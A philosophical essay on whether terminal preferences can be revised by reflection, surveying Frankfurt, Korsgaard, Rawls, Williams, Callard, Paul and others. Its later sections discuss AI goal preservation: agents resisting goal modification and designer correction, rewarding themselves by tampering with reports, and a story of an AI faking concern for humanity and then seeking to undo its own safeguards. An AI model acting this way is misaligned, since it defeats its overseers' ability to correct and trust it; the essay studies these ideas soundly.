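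On Watson's account, the regress stops because nobody can step back from all her values at once. A person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of other ends she holds. This explains how the wife could criticise her obedience, but it also means she would be judging it by another of her ends.

Frankfurt's later work reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Peeters argues in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt's later ideas stop the regress but don't explain what makes someone a person. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt traces people's final ends to love. He counts as love any concern for a thing for its own sake that a person cannot simply decide to drop. Parents' love for their children makes the children valuable to them, and doesn't usually come from noticing how valuable the children are. Frankfurt also argues that things matter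 only if they make an important difference, so nobody can find out what matters without already knowing which differences are important. He concludes that a person who tried to set aside everything she cared about, in order to ask what was worth caring about, would have nothing to reason from.

Frankfurt agrees with Hume that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger involves no error of logic, but he calls the man who has this preference "volitionally irrational", because he is willing to do what other people could not bring themselves to do. Frankfurt says the same of someone who loves suffering or death for its own sake. Such a person has made no mistake, but his will is "deformed". This criticism comes from outside, because if the man loves suffering wholeheartedly, his own reflection will only confirm that he does.

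Endorsing an end may therefore be more like making a decision about it than judging its worth. Michael Bratman, whose view Shemmer adopts, thinks that people endorse a desire when they have a policy of treating it as giving them reasons, follow that policy, and have no other policies that conflict with it. They don't need a prior reason for adopting the policy, and they don't need to believe that there is one. Frankfurt likewise allows second-order volitions to be capricious. If this is all endorsement involves, endorsing a preference is not evidence that it is worth having.

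### Korsgaard's test

Korsgaard wants endorsement to be more than a decision. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she describes a person who feels a strong impulse to act, "backs up" from it, and asks whether it is really a reason. She thinks that calling it a reason means saying it has survived this kind of scrutiny, so she needs to explain what test it must pass.

Korsgaard's answer comes from Kant. A free will has to act on some principle, but nothing outside it can impose one, so we can require only that the agent could will the principle as a law. The agent therefore states what she would do and why, and asks whether she could will acting in that way as a law. In an example Korsgaard borrows from Plato, a man may keep a friend's weapon because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone, and he may keep his own weapon because he wants it. So neither keeping the friend's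 weapon nor wanting a weapon is wrong in itself, but it is wrong for him to keep the friend's weapon because he wants it for himself.

The result of the test depends on whom the law is for, which depends on the agent's *practical identity*. This is Korsgaard's term for a description under which the agent values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a Christian or a doctor. An egoist needs a law that covers only his own life, while someone who sees herself as a member of a community of all rational beings needs one that they could all accept. The wife can will her obedience as a law if she thinks of herself above all as a dutiful wife, but probably can't if she thinks of herself above all as one person among equals.

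The test can therefore lead someone to reject a terminal preference, but it relies on a practical identity that person already values. Korsgaard accepts that this leaves "an element of relativism". She argues that people who value any practical identity must also value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If that argument works, there is one end, humanity, that nobody can reject on reflection. It still would not require the man who counts grass to stop, since he can value humanity and keep counting.

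If nothing is a reason until an agent has endorsed it, she seems to need a reason to accept this test, and that reason would have to pass the test too. Korsgaard thinks the authority of one's own mind needs no further support, because people who reflect cannot help thinking they ought to do what they conclude they have reason to do. Most people probably cannot help thinking this, but Enoch would object, as he did about agency, that something does not gain authority by being unavoidable.

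Other critics object that if a person can stand back from her desires, they become mere events in her mind, with no bearing on what she should do. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that even if desires originate outside reason, reason can give them a role in deliberation.

### Bringing ends into reflective equilibrium

When people endorse or reject a desire, they usually leave their other values unchanged. John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* allows any of those values to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and continues until her principles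 and judgements agree.

The wife approves of her upbringing because she thinks children should become what their parents want. Suppose her neighbour is raising his son to be a thief, and she is sure the boy should not become one. She could give up this judgement and approve of the neighbour. Or she could amend her principle, so that children should become what their parents want only if what the parents want is good. She would then have to ask whether it was good to want her to be obedient, which her old principle did not require.

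If she adjusted principles to fit her initial judgements, with only minor corrections, she would reach a *narrow* equilibrium. To reach a *wide* one, she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology and other fields. Nobody can do this completely. Elijah Millgram argues in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that, for the foreseeable future, philosophers can use the method only for a limited range of problems.

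Rawls also suggests discarding judgements that people make without confidence. Critics object that this may exclude the judgements people most need. The wife might have only a faint sense that her own wishes matter, because her parents discouraged it. If she discards it at the start, she may never find the principles that would support it.

If this leads the wife to stop valuing obedience, she seems to have revised a terminal preference. A deeper preference for coherence, which a Humean might say she was only applying, can't explain why she gave up obedience, because she could also have made her views coherent by approving of the neighbour. A better Humean explanation is that she cared more about the boy than about her principle. That concern did help to produce the change, but obedience had never been a means of satisfying it. Someone else might have resolved the conflict the other way,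 and this example doesn't settle whether people who start from different judgements would end up agreeing.

### Deliberating from the motives one has

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams argues that people have reason to do only what they could come to be motivated to do by deliberating from their existing motives. He later wrote that this requires a "sound deliberative route" from those motives to the action. The motives include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as ordinary desires, but a desire that depends on a false belief gives no reason to act. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the liquid in front of him if it is petrol, even if he believes it is gin.

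Williams illustrates the limit with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. But Owen hates everything about military life and has no motive that joining would serve. Williams thinks the family's claim could be true only if rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to join, whatever motives he started with. He can't see how it could, since Owen has no relevant motive to reason from. If Owen did have one, such as a wish to please his grandfather, he would have a reason to join, but it would depend on that motive.

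This limit is looser than it sounds, because Williams thinks deliberation includes more than finding means. People can also work out how to fit two plans into one week, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They can imagine an outcome more concretely, which Williams says may destroy a desire or create a new one. Suppose Owen pictures life in a regiment in detail and is drawn to the comradeship. If he had always wanted close friends, he has found a new way to satisfy an old desire. If he hadn't, he has acquired a terminal preference that none of his earlier motives supported, and it is hard to say whether he reached it by deliberation. Williams accepts that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion.

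### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai disputed this in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". Williams credits Kolnai with observing that merely discovering that one thing causes another is not practical reasoning. David Wiggins replied in the 1970s that Aristotle's phrase also covers what would *constitute* an end. On this reading, much of the difficulty in deliberation is finding a specific, practicable description of something a person wants only in vague terms.

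Suppose a man wants to honour his dead mother for its own sake. He could put up a marble monument, look after her garden or publish her poems. Each would be an instance of honouring her rather than a means to it. He rejects the monument because she hated display, and after some thought he decides on the poems.

Henry Richardson developed this idea most fully, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). In Richardson's account, people *specify* an end by adding details such as how, when and for whom they will pursue it, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. They choose between specifications by asking which fits best with their other ends, much as in reflective equilibrium. The man might choose the poems over the garden partly because he also wants to spend more time with his sister, who could help him edit them.

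When someone makes an end more specific, the result is partly new and partly the same as the original. Suppose a man's wish to honour his mother rules out a monument but leaves open whether to publish her poems or tend her garden. By choosing the poems, he makes his end more definite. The original end still partly constrains the new one. If he finds a note asking that nobody ever read the poems, he will probably conclude that publishing them would not honour her, and reconsider. If he published them anyway, he would have come to care about the poems for some other reason.

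### A theorem about refining one's values

London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to gain from thinking harder about what it wants. Their theorem resembles an older one by I. J. Good, which states that free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. People often hesitate to think harder about what they want because it takes time and may unsettle them.

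In their model, an agent has an option A and values it at U₀(A). Reflection will split A into two versions that she has not yet distinguished. She doesn't know in advance how much she will value them, so we can write these unknown values as *u*₁ and *u*₂, and write *q* for the probability that doing A would turn out to mean doing the first version. London and Mohseni assume a "refinement reflection principle":

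U₀(A) = the expected value of *q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂

In words, the value she puts on A now must equal the average value she expects to put on it after reflecting. If she expects to value A more later, she should already value it more now. The theorem applies when A is at least as good as her other options, both versions are possible, and she thinks she might value them differently. The expected value of her best option after reflection is then strictly higher than the value of her best option now.

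The proof is that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever the numbers differ. Suppose a woman values spending Sundays with her brother at 10. On reflection, she distinguishes Sundays when they go for a walk, which she values at 14, from Sundays when they watch television, which she values at 6. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10, but she can now suggest a walk and get 14.

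Before reflecting, she would not know whether she would find this difference. If she thought there was a 50% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of finding that both kinds of Sunday were worth 10, she would expect her best option to be worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. Reflection would then have an expected value of 2.

She gains only if she can choose between the two versions. If her brother always decides what they do, knowing that she prefers walks does her no good. The basic theorem also assumes that she loses nothing by reflecting. London and Mohseni show that if each round involves a fixed loss and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the loss. If three rounds would bring gains of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each involves a loss of 0.8, she should stop after two, for a net gain of 3 − 1.6 = 1.4.

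The reflection principle is the most questionable assumption. The hospice nurse, for example, would go numb if she pictured her patients' deaths again and again. If she values comforting them at 10 and expects to value it at only 2 after enough such reflection, the principle implies that she should already value it at 2. That would be absurd, because she expects the reflection to damage her concern rather than inform it. The principle is reasonable only for someone who trusts the reflection she is about to go through.

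London and Mohseni limit their claim in a way that partly deals with such cases. They say they are modelling "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not transformations of preference. Their main example fits this description. An arborist and a baker are about to fight over a rare orange they have found. After thinking or talking about what they want, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so both can have everything they want. But they wanted the orange only as a means, so neither has revised a terminal preference.

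The same method can sometimes resolve a conflict between two terminal preferences without weighing one against the other. Suppose a man cares about both honesty and kindness and is wondering whether to tell a friend that her novel is bad. The table gives illustrative scores for his options.

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Tell her (before refinement) | 8 | 3 |
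| Tell her gently, in private | 9 | 7 |
| Tell her bluntly, in front of others | 7 | −1 |

At first, telling her is more honest and saying nothing is kinder, so he seems to need to decide how much kindness he would give up for more honesty. Once he distinguishes two ways of telling her, the gentle one is best on both counts. London and Mohseni prove only that such an option will turn up with some positive probability, provided that the agent has not already ruled it out. If no way of telling her scored above 6 for kindness, he would still have to choose between the two values.

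### Choosing something to live for

None of this explains how people acquire ends that their existing ends do not contain. David Schmidtz proposed one explanation in his 1994 paper "Choosing Ends". He pointed out that some ends, which he called "maieutic" (from the Greek for midwifery), can be achieved only by coming to have other ends. For instance, someone who wants to settle on a career does so by coming to want what people in that career pursue.

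A person can have an instrumental reason to adopt a terminal preference. Suppose a widower spent most of his life caring for his wife and now has nothing that he much wants to do. He wants something to live for, so he decides to restore the organ in the village church. The restoration will give him that only if he comes to care about the organ for its own sake, and not merely as a way to fill the afternoons.

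Frankfurt would question whether people need such reasons to live. Williams had argued in another essay that a person's projects give him his reason to go on living. Frankfurt replies that this is true only of seriously depressed people. Most people, he thinks, simply love being alive, and want projects because they expect to be around and would rather not be bored. This doesn't undermine Schmidtz's explanation, since avoiding boredom would also be a reason to acquire new ends, and the widower may well be depressed.

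Frankfurt's view that love is involuntary creates a more serious difficulty. The widower can't start to care about the organ just by deciding to, but he can spend his mornings in the organ loft, learn how the pipes work and see whether he becomes absorbed. If he does, he will have a new terminal preference. He will also have acted on an older one, his wish for something to live for, but beekeeping would have satisfied that wish equally well. The wish explains why he looked for a new end, but it doesn't show that the organ is worth his devotion.

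### Learning from experience what matters

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argues that people can learn what is worth wanting much as they learn what the world is like. Suppose a student takes a laboratory job for the money and is surprised to enjoy the afternoons when the group is stuck and has to work out a problem together. After many such afternoons, she concludes that solving problems with other people is worth doing for its own sake, and she looks for more of it elsewhere.

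Millgram argues that people keep meeting situations for which neither evolution nor their upbringing has prepared them. An agent who could reason only about how to achieve the ends she already had would go on pursuing them even when they no longer suited her circumstances, so she needs to be able to learn new ends from experience. Millgram thinks pleasure helps her do this because it is a sign that something is worth having, rather than the thing she is really after.

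A Humean will suspect that the student wanted an enjoyable life all along and has only discovered a new source of enjoyment. We can test this by supposing she learns that someone had been putting a euphoric drug in the laboratory's coffee on those afternoons. If she wanted only enjoyment, she should want more of the drug. If she had taken her enjoyment as evidence about the work, she should withdraw her conclusion, as she would withdraw a measurement from a faulty instrument. Many people would withdraw the conclusion, which suggests that they do not treat pleasure as their only end.

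This supports Millgram's description of how people think, but it doesn't establish that there is anything for them to learn. An instrument can be faulty only if there is something for it to measure. Realists can say that the student is finding out what is really worthwhile. An anti-realist such as Street would have to say that the student's new end reflects a discovery about herself, namely what she is disposed to value when nothing interferes with her reactions.

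### Aspiring to a value one does not yet hold

The student in the laboratory found her new end by accident, but some people set out to acquire one. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses someone who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music, which currently bores her. She may have to bribe herself to keep listening, perhaps with chocolate.

Callard thinks this student has a puzzling sort of reason. She can't be acting on a love of music, because she doesn't have it yet. But if her real reason were to impress her friends, Callard would call that ambition, and the student could stop once they were impressed. The aspiring student has a vague idea that there is something valuable in the music, and she knows that her idea is inadequate. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate a better reason that the student hopes to understand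 later.

If Callard is right, aspiration fits badly with Williams's account. The student's present motives give her some reason to attend the class, but she does not think they justify it. She expects that only her later self will be able to say properly why it was worthwhile. A defender of Williams could answer that she already has a suitable motive, the desire to love what is worth loving. Coming to love music would then be a way of specifying that deeper preference. This makes the student easier to understand, although it may credit her with an ideal she has never considered. It also leaves out her view that the music itself, not her wish to be a certain sort of person, will turn out to justify her efforts.

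A recruit to a cult might also say that he will understand later why it was right to join. His prediction could well come true, since the cult will make sure he comes to share its values. The music student can check her progress by noticing whether she hears more in a piece than she did a month ago, but the recruit will also think he is making progress. Deciding between the student's case and the recruit's requires a view on whether to judge such changes by a person's present values or her future ones.

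### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices, people cannot estimate what the new life would be worth to them. *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen 2017) explains that these choices involve transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have learned without having them and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

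People often make big decisions by imagining what each possible future would be like for them and choosing the one they would find best. Paul thinks a woman deciding whether to have her first child can't do this, because she doesn't know what being a parent is like or what she will want once she is one. She therefore can't assign a value to becoming a parent. Paul concludes that if she wants to choose rationally on the basis of what her experiences would be like, she has to ask instead whether she wants to *discover* what parenthood is like and who she would become. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of "revelation".

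Some critics, including Richard Pettigrew, think ordinary decision theory can deal with the problem. The woman can treat the value of parenthood as one more uncertainty. Suppose that, after talking to parents who resemble her, she thinks it 60% likely that parenthood will be worth 15 to her and 40% likely that it will be worth 4. She should then value it at 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6, and choose it over a childless life worth 10. She can make this calculation without knowing what parenthood is like. But the 15 and the 4 describe how she would value her life after parenthood had changed her, so the calculation assumes that she should now defer to preferences she does not yet have.

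McQueen accepts that Paul has found a real problem but thinks revelation should often carry little weight. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war zone in Syria. On Paul's approach, she could go because she values finding out what it is like and how it will change her. McQueen thinks she should also consider who she is now and what her commitments require. If she became a doctor to relieve suffering, she has a reason to go, whatever it turns out to be like. Such choices also affect other people, and a parent who had a child purely out of curiosity would have a poor justification to offer the child. Paul allows that a decision can have other good grounds, so the two disagree mainly about emphasis.

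On either account, Julia decides by applying something she already values, whether discovery or the relief of suffering. Any new terminal preferences come afterwards, from the experience. Suppose she returns from Syria and no longer cares about the quiet practice she used to love for its own sake. If she can say what she saw there that makes her old life seem less worthwhile, reflection has played a part in the change. But she may find only that her old life no longer moves her, just as the dying would not move the nurse. In that case, she has lost an end without finding anything wrong with it.

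## Whether an agent has reason to keep its present goals

If the hospice nurse knew that picturing her patients' deaths would leave her numb, she would probably refuse to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, gives a more extreme example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi will refuse because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. To refuse, he doesn't need to believe that his values are correct or care about having them for its own sake.

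### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that nearly any agent that plans ahead will try to keep its present goals. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro predicts that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal.

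Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to its terminal goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. This argument for *goal preservation* applies only to terminal goals, since an intelligent agent will readily change its instrumental goals when it learns that they don't serve its terminal ones.

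An agent with such a reason should not always act on it. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips and will make 100 if its goal stays the same, but there is a 20% chance that someone will change its goal, in which case it will make none. Preventing this would save 20 paperclips on average. If prevention used up enough wire for 30 paperclips, the agent should accept the risk. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's claim by imagining an agent whose desires are picked at random, and finds that instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. But this finding is only about what is likely, and Gallow thinks it gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

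Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. Someone who is unsure what she wants can welcome reflection as a way of finding out. Gandhi has no such reason to take the pill, because it would teach him nothing about what he already wants.

### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an agent with almost any final goal could in principle have almost any degree of intelligence, so nearly every combination of the two is possible. On this view, a very intelligent agent could go on wanting something as pointless as paperclips. By "intelligence", Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. There are some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not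 stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and does not imply that they are all equally likely or easy to build. *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 paper, defends a narrower version, that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

Hume's view that belief alone never motivates would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Parfit may be right that the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is irrational, but that man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his operations to fall on Tuesdays, which is all Bostrom needs. The thesis is even compatible with moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, as long as an agent could be an excellent planner without being able to understand them fully. It implies only that an agent can be good at achieving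 its goals without having good goals, so it leaves open whether a terminal preference can be mistaken.

### Three ways of evaluating the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument for goal preservation into mathematical form and explore where it fails. In one of their models, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses which utility function to have at the next step. To compare actions at time *t*, it estimates a sum over all later steps:

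the expected value of *u*(step *t*) + γ × *u*(step *t* + 1) + γ² × *u*(step *t* + 2) + …

Here *u* gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves two things open. One is whether *u* is the utility function the agent has now or the one it will have at each step. The other is whether the agent takes into account that changing itself will change how it behaves. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

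- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will behave in the same way whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self will behave.

Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it makes 10 a day with 10 days left. It could keep this goal or switch to the goal of drawing circles, which it would satisfy by 100 units a day while making no paperclips. This example ignores γ and the limit of 1 on each step's score. Judged by the agent's present goal, keeping the goal is worth 10 × 10 = 100 and switching is worth 0. Judged by the goal it would have after the choice, keeping is still worth 100, but switching is worth 10 × 100 = 1,000.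 An ignorant agent predicts that it will go on making paperclips whether or not it switches.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps it |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every situation the top score of 1. Its expected total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may therefore damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn itself into versions that also choose optimally by its original utility function, though it may still rewrite itself to run faster.

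To illustrate, they imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a computer. It discovers a bug that lets it give itself a utility of 1, whatever happens, by typing a command. A hedonistic agent will type the command. A realistic agent will not, because it can foresee that its future self would no longer try to win. However, the theorem does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports victories that never happened, since this would leave the agent's utility function unchanged.

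The theorems describe what each kind of agent will do but do not show which way of evaluating the future is correct. We could say that the hedonistic agent never really wanted paperclips, and that its deeper goal was to have satisfied goals. People may want both particular outcomes and satisfied goals. A Stoic who limits her desires to what she can get is acting a little like a hedonistic agent, and she is not obviously making a mistake.

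The figure of 1,000 also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A utility function represents one agent's preferences and doesn't determine how its units compare with another function's. We could just as well describe the circle-drawer as getting 5 units a day, and then switching would be worth only 50. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that every utility function has the same maximum.

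Realistic agents have a drawback too, because they will resist correction if their designers specified the wrong goal. If the designers intended an agent's utility function to change as it learned more about what people value, the agent will want to stop learning. The wife who values obedience could reason the same way. If she expects reflection to make her less obedient, and she judges that change only by her preference for obedience, she has a reason not to reflect, but that reason is not evidence that obedience is worth wanting.

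### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. The paper distinguishes *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for reasons), and Bostrom's argument relies only on the first. The timing problem is that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Before the change, it has not yet failed to pursue the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

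In one example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday, when she still had the goal. Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality does not forbid abandoning a goal. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

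A common view of means-rationality seems to allow agents to give up their present goals. On this view, rationality requires people not to have an end while refusing to take the necessary means. A man who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train can meet this requirement either by training or by giving up the marathon. If giving up an end always meets the requirement, it is hard to see how it could also break it.

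A critic replies with a simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this, but she doesn't press the button. According to the critic, Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides to let the goal lapse, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something she knows is necessary for it.

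Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of the means to its goal, as Marian would if she threw away her only brush. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that loses its goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it.

The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if she fails to take the necessary means, whether or not she achieves her goal. This seems right. Suppose Marian throws away her brush, thinking she has no other way to get the wall painted, and a neighbour unexpectedly paints it blue for her. She gets what she wanted, but throwing away the brush was still irrational. The example of the marathon runner does not help Southan and colleagues much either. He gives up his goal because he has decided it isn't worth the training, whereas Marian still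 thinks the wall is worth painting when she lets her goal lapse.

Ronya's case is more convincing than Marian's, and a distinction from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, and others are not. Ronya presumably wants to eat cake on Tuesday only if she will still want it then, so losing the desire frustrates nothing she cares about on Monday. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue because her mother would have liked it, she wants this whether or not she will still care tomorrow. Gandhi's wish that people should live doesn't depend on his continuing to have it either. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies to Marian and Gandhi but not to Ronya.

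It might also matter whether Marian has started painting. In Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, instrumental requirements come from what a person is already intentionally doing, not from what she merely intends to do. John Brunero objects that this is too narrow, because people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend but have not yet begun. If Brunero is right, Marian could make the same mistake before she starts painting.

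Even if the timing problem were sound, Marian would still have a *reason* to press the button. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* describes the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of its goals. Pressing the button promotes Marian's goal. Bostrom can then predict that agents will tend to keep their goals by assuming only that they usually act on such reasons when nothing outweighs them. Southan writes that the timing problem paper has a narrow target, and that there may be other grounds for expecting an AI system to preserve its goals.

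### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goal

Southan and colleagues set ends-rationality aside, but an agent that chose its ends for reasons might well give up paperclips. In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that people who fear superintelligent AI overlook this possibility because they use "intelligence" in two senses. To be a threat, an AI system would need *general* intelligence, which means matching or exceeding people in all relevant domains. The orthogonality thesis concerns only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They argue that a superintelligent agent would surpass people in ethics too, so an agent clever enough to turn everyone into paperclips should also be able to see that doing so would be wrong, and change its goal.

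Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. It is supposed to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why its thinking should stop before it realises that its goals are worth reflecting on, since that limit seems arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such an agent could reflect on its goal, but doubts that the agent would change it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maker to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it has not yet changed its goal, it will judge "better" by the number of paperclips, and the goal that leads to the most paperclips will usually be the one it already has. The Go machine could likewise understand that killing everyone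 would reduce pleasure in the world, or break the Ten Commandments, without caring about either.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the agent could not broaden its view and recognise something worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer nearly makes it true by definition that reflection never changes a terminal goal. By the same reasoning, if the wife came to reject obedience after thinking about her neighbour's son, we would have to say she had only ever wanted to obey until she found a reason not to. Häggström later admitted that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of the kind in dispute.

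Häggström's argument is strongest when the agent has only one value. If the man who counts grass cares about nothing else, he has no other standard for criticising his counting. Most people have several values and can use one to question another. A realistic agent could also have several values, but its utility function would already specify each one's exact weight, and it would judge any change by the weighted total. People's values are rarely so definite. When the wife decided how much the boy's welfare mattered compared with her principle, she probably did not apply a weighting she already had.

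Häggström accepts that the argument would fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Parfit believed there are objective truths about what matters, but he denied that believing them must motivate anyone. He could therefore agree with Häggström that a superintelligent agent might go on making paperclips, and add that the agent would be wrong to care about them.

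### When changing a goal serves it

Sometimes an agent can best achieve its present goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful agent, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maker. If the paperclip maker refuses to adopt the same goal, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Agreeing would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that an agent might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

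A change of goal can also make a promise believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system that offers Alice a reward for being nice to it. Suppose her help would let it make 10 more paperclips, and the reward would use up the wire for 3. Once she has helped, the system can make 10 extra paperclips if it keeps the reward but only 7 if it pays, so it will break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the system first changes its utility function to subtract 5 whenever it breaks a promise, breaking this one is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than 7. If Alice can see this change, she will help, and the system will get 7 extra paperclips instead of none.

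This works only if the agent cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues think that in an extremely competitive world, agents might keep giving up a little more of their original goals to become better allies or make more credible threats. An agent that started out wanting only paperclips might end up giving them only a tiny share of its concern. Even this could be better by its original standard than keeping the goal intact and being destroyed. Miller and colleagues conclude that in such environments an agent's goals may depend on how intelligent it is, contrary to the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis.

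Omohundro and Bostrom describe other exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing that part takes too much memory. An agent might also have a goal about its own goals, as when someone wants to become a person who is moved by compassion. *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, gives an artificial example. An agent's only goal is to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press the right-hand button instead. Pressing the right-hand button changes its goal back. The agent can keep its original goal only by never pressing the left-hand button.

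Bostrom also gives the more familiar example of a man who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, predicting that he will come to love the child for its own sake. He may already want to be someone who cares about another person in this way, or he may want the experiences and social role of a parent, of which loving the child is a necessary part. In either case, he acquires a new terminal preference because doing so serves one he already has. But he may be less able to predict how parenthood will change him than Bostrom assumes.

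In all these cases, the agent uses its present goal to decide whether to change. None of them shows that the original goal was mistaken. But after the change, the agent judges by its new goal and may want to protect it just as strongly. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker reassures people by giving itself a real concern for humanity. Once it is powerful enough to do as it likes, it searches its own code for any mechanism its earlier self may have left to change it back.

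### Whose values should judge the change

Most people think Gandhi is right to refuse the pill. Suppose we offer a contented murderer a pill that would make him want to spare people. His present goals give him the same kind of reason to refuse it that Gandhi has, yet most people would want him to take it. This suggests that we approve of Gandhi's refusal partly because we approve of his values. Southan makes a similar point about Ally, an altruist, and Egon, who cares only about himself. Anyone who thinks both of them should protect their goals needs to explain why, because the fact that a goal is terminal is not obviously a reason to keep it.

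In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as a corrupted later self.

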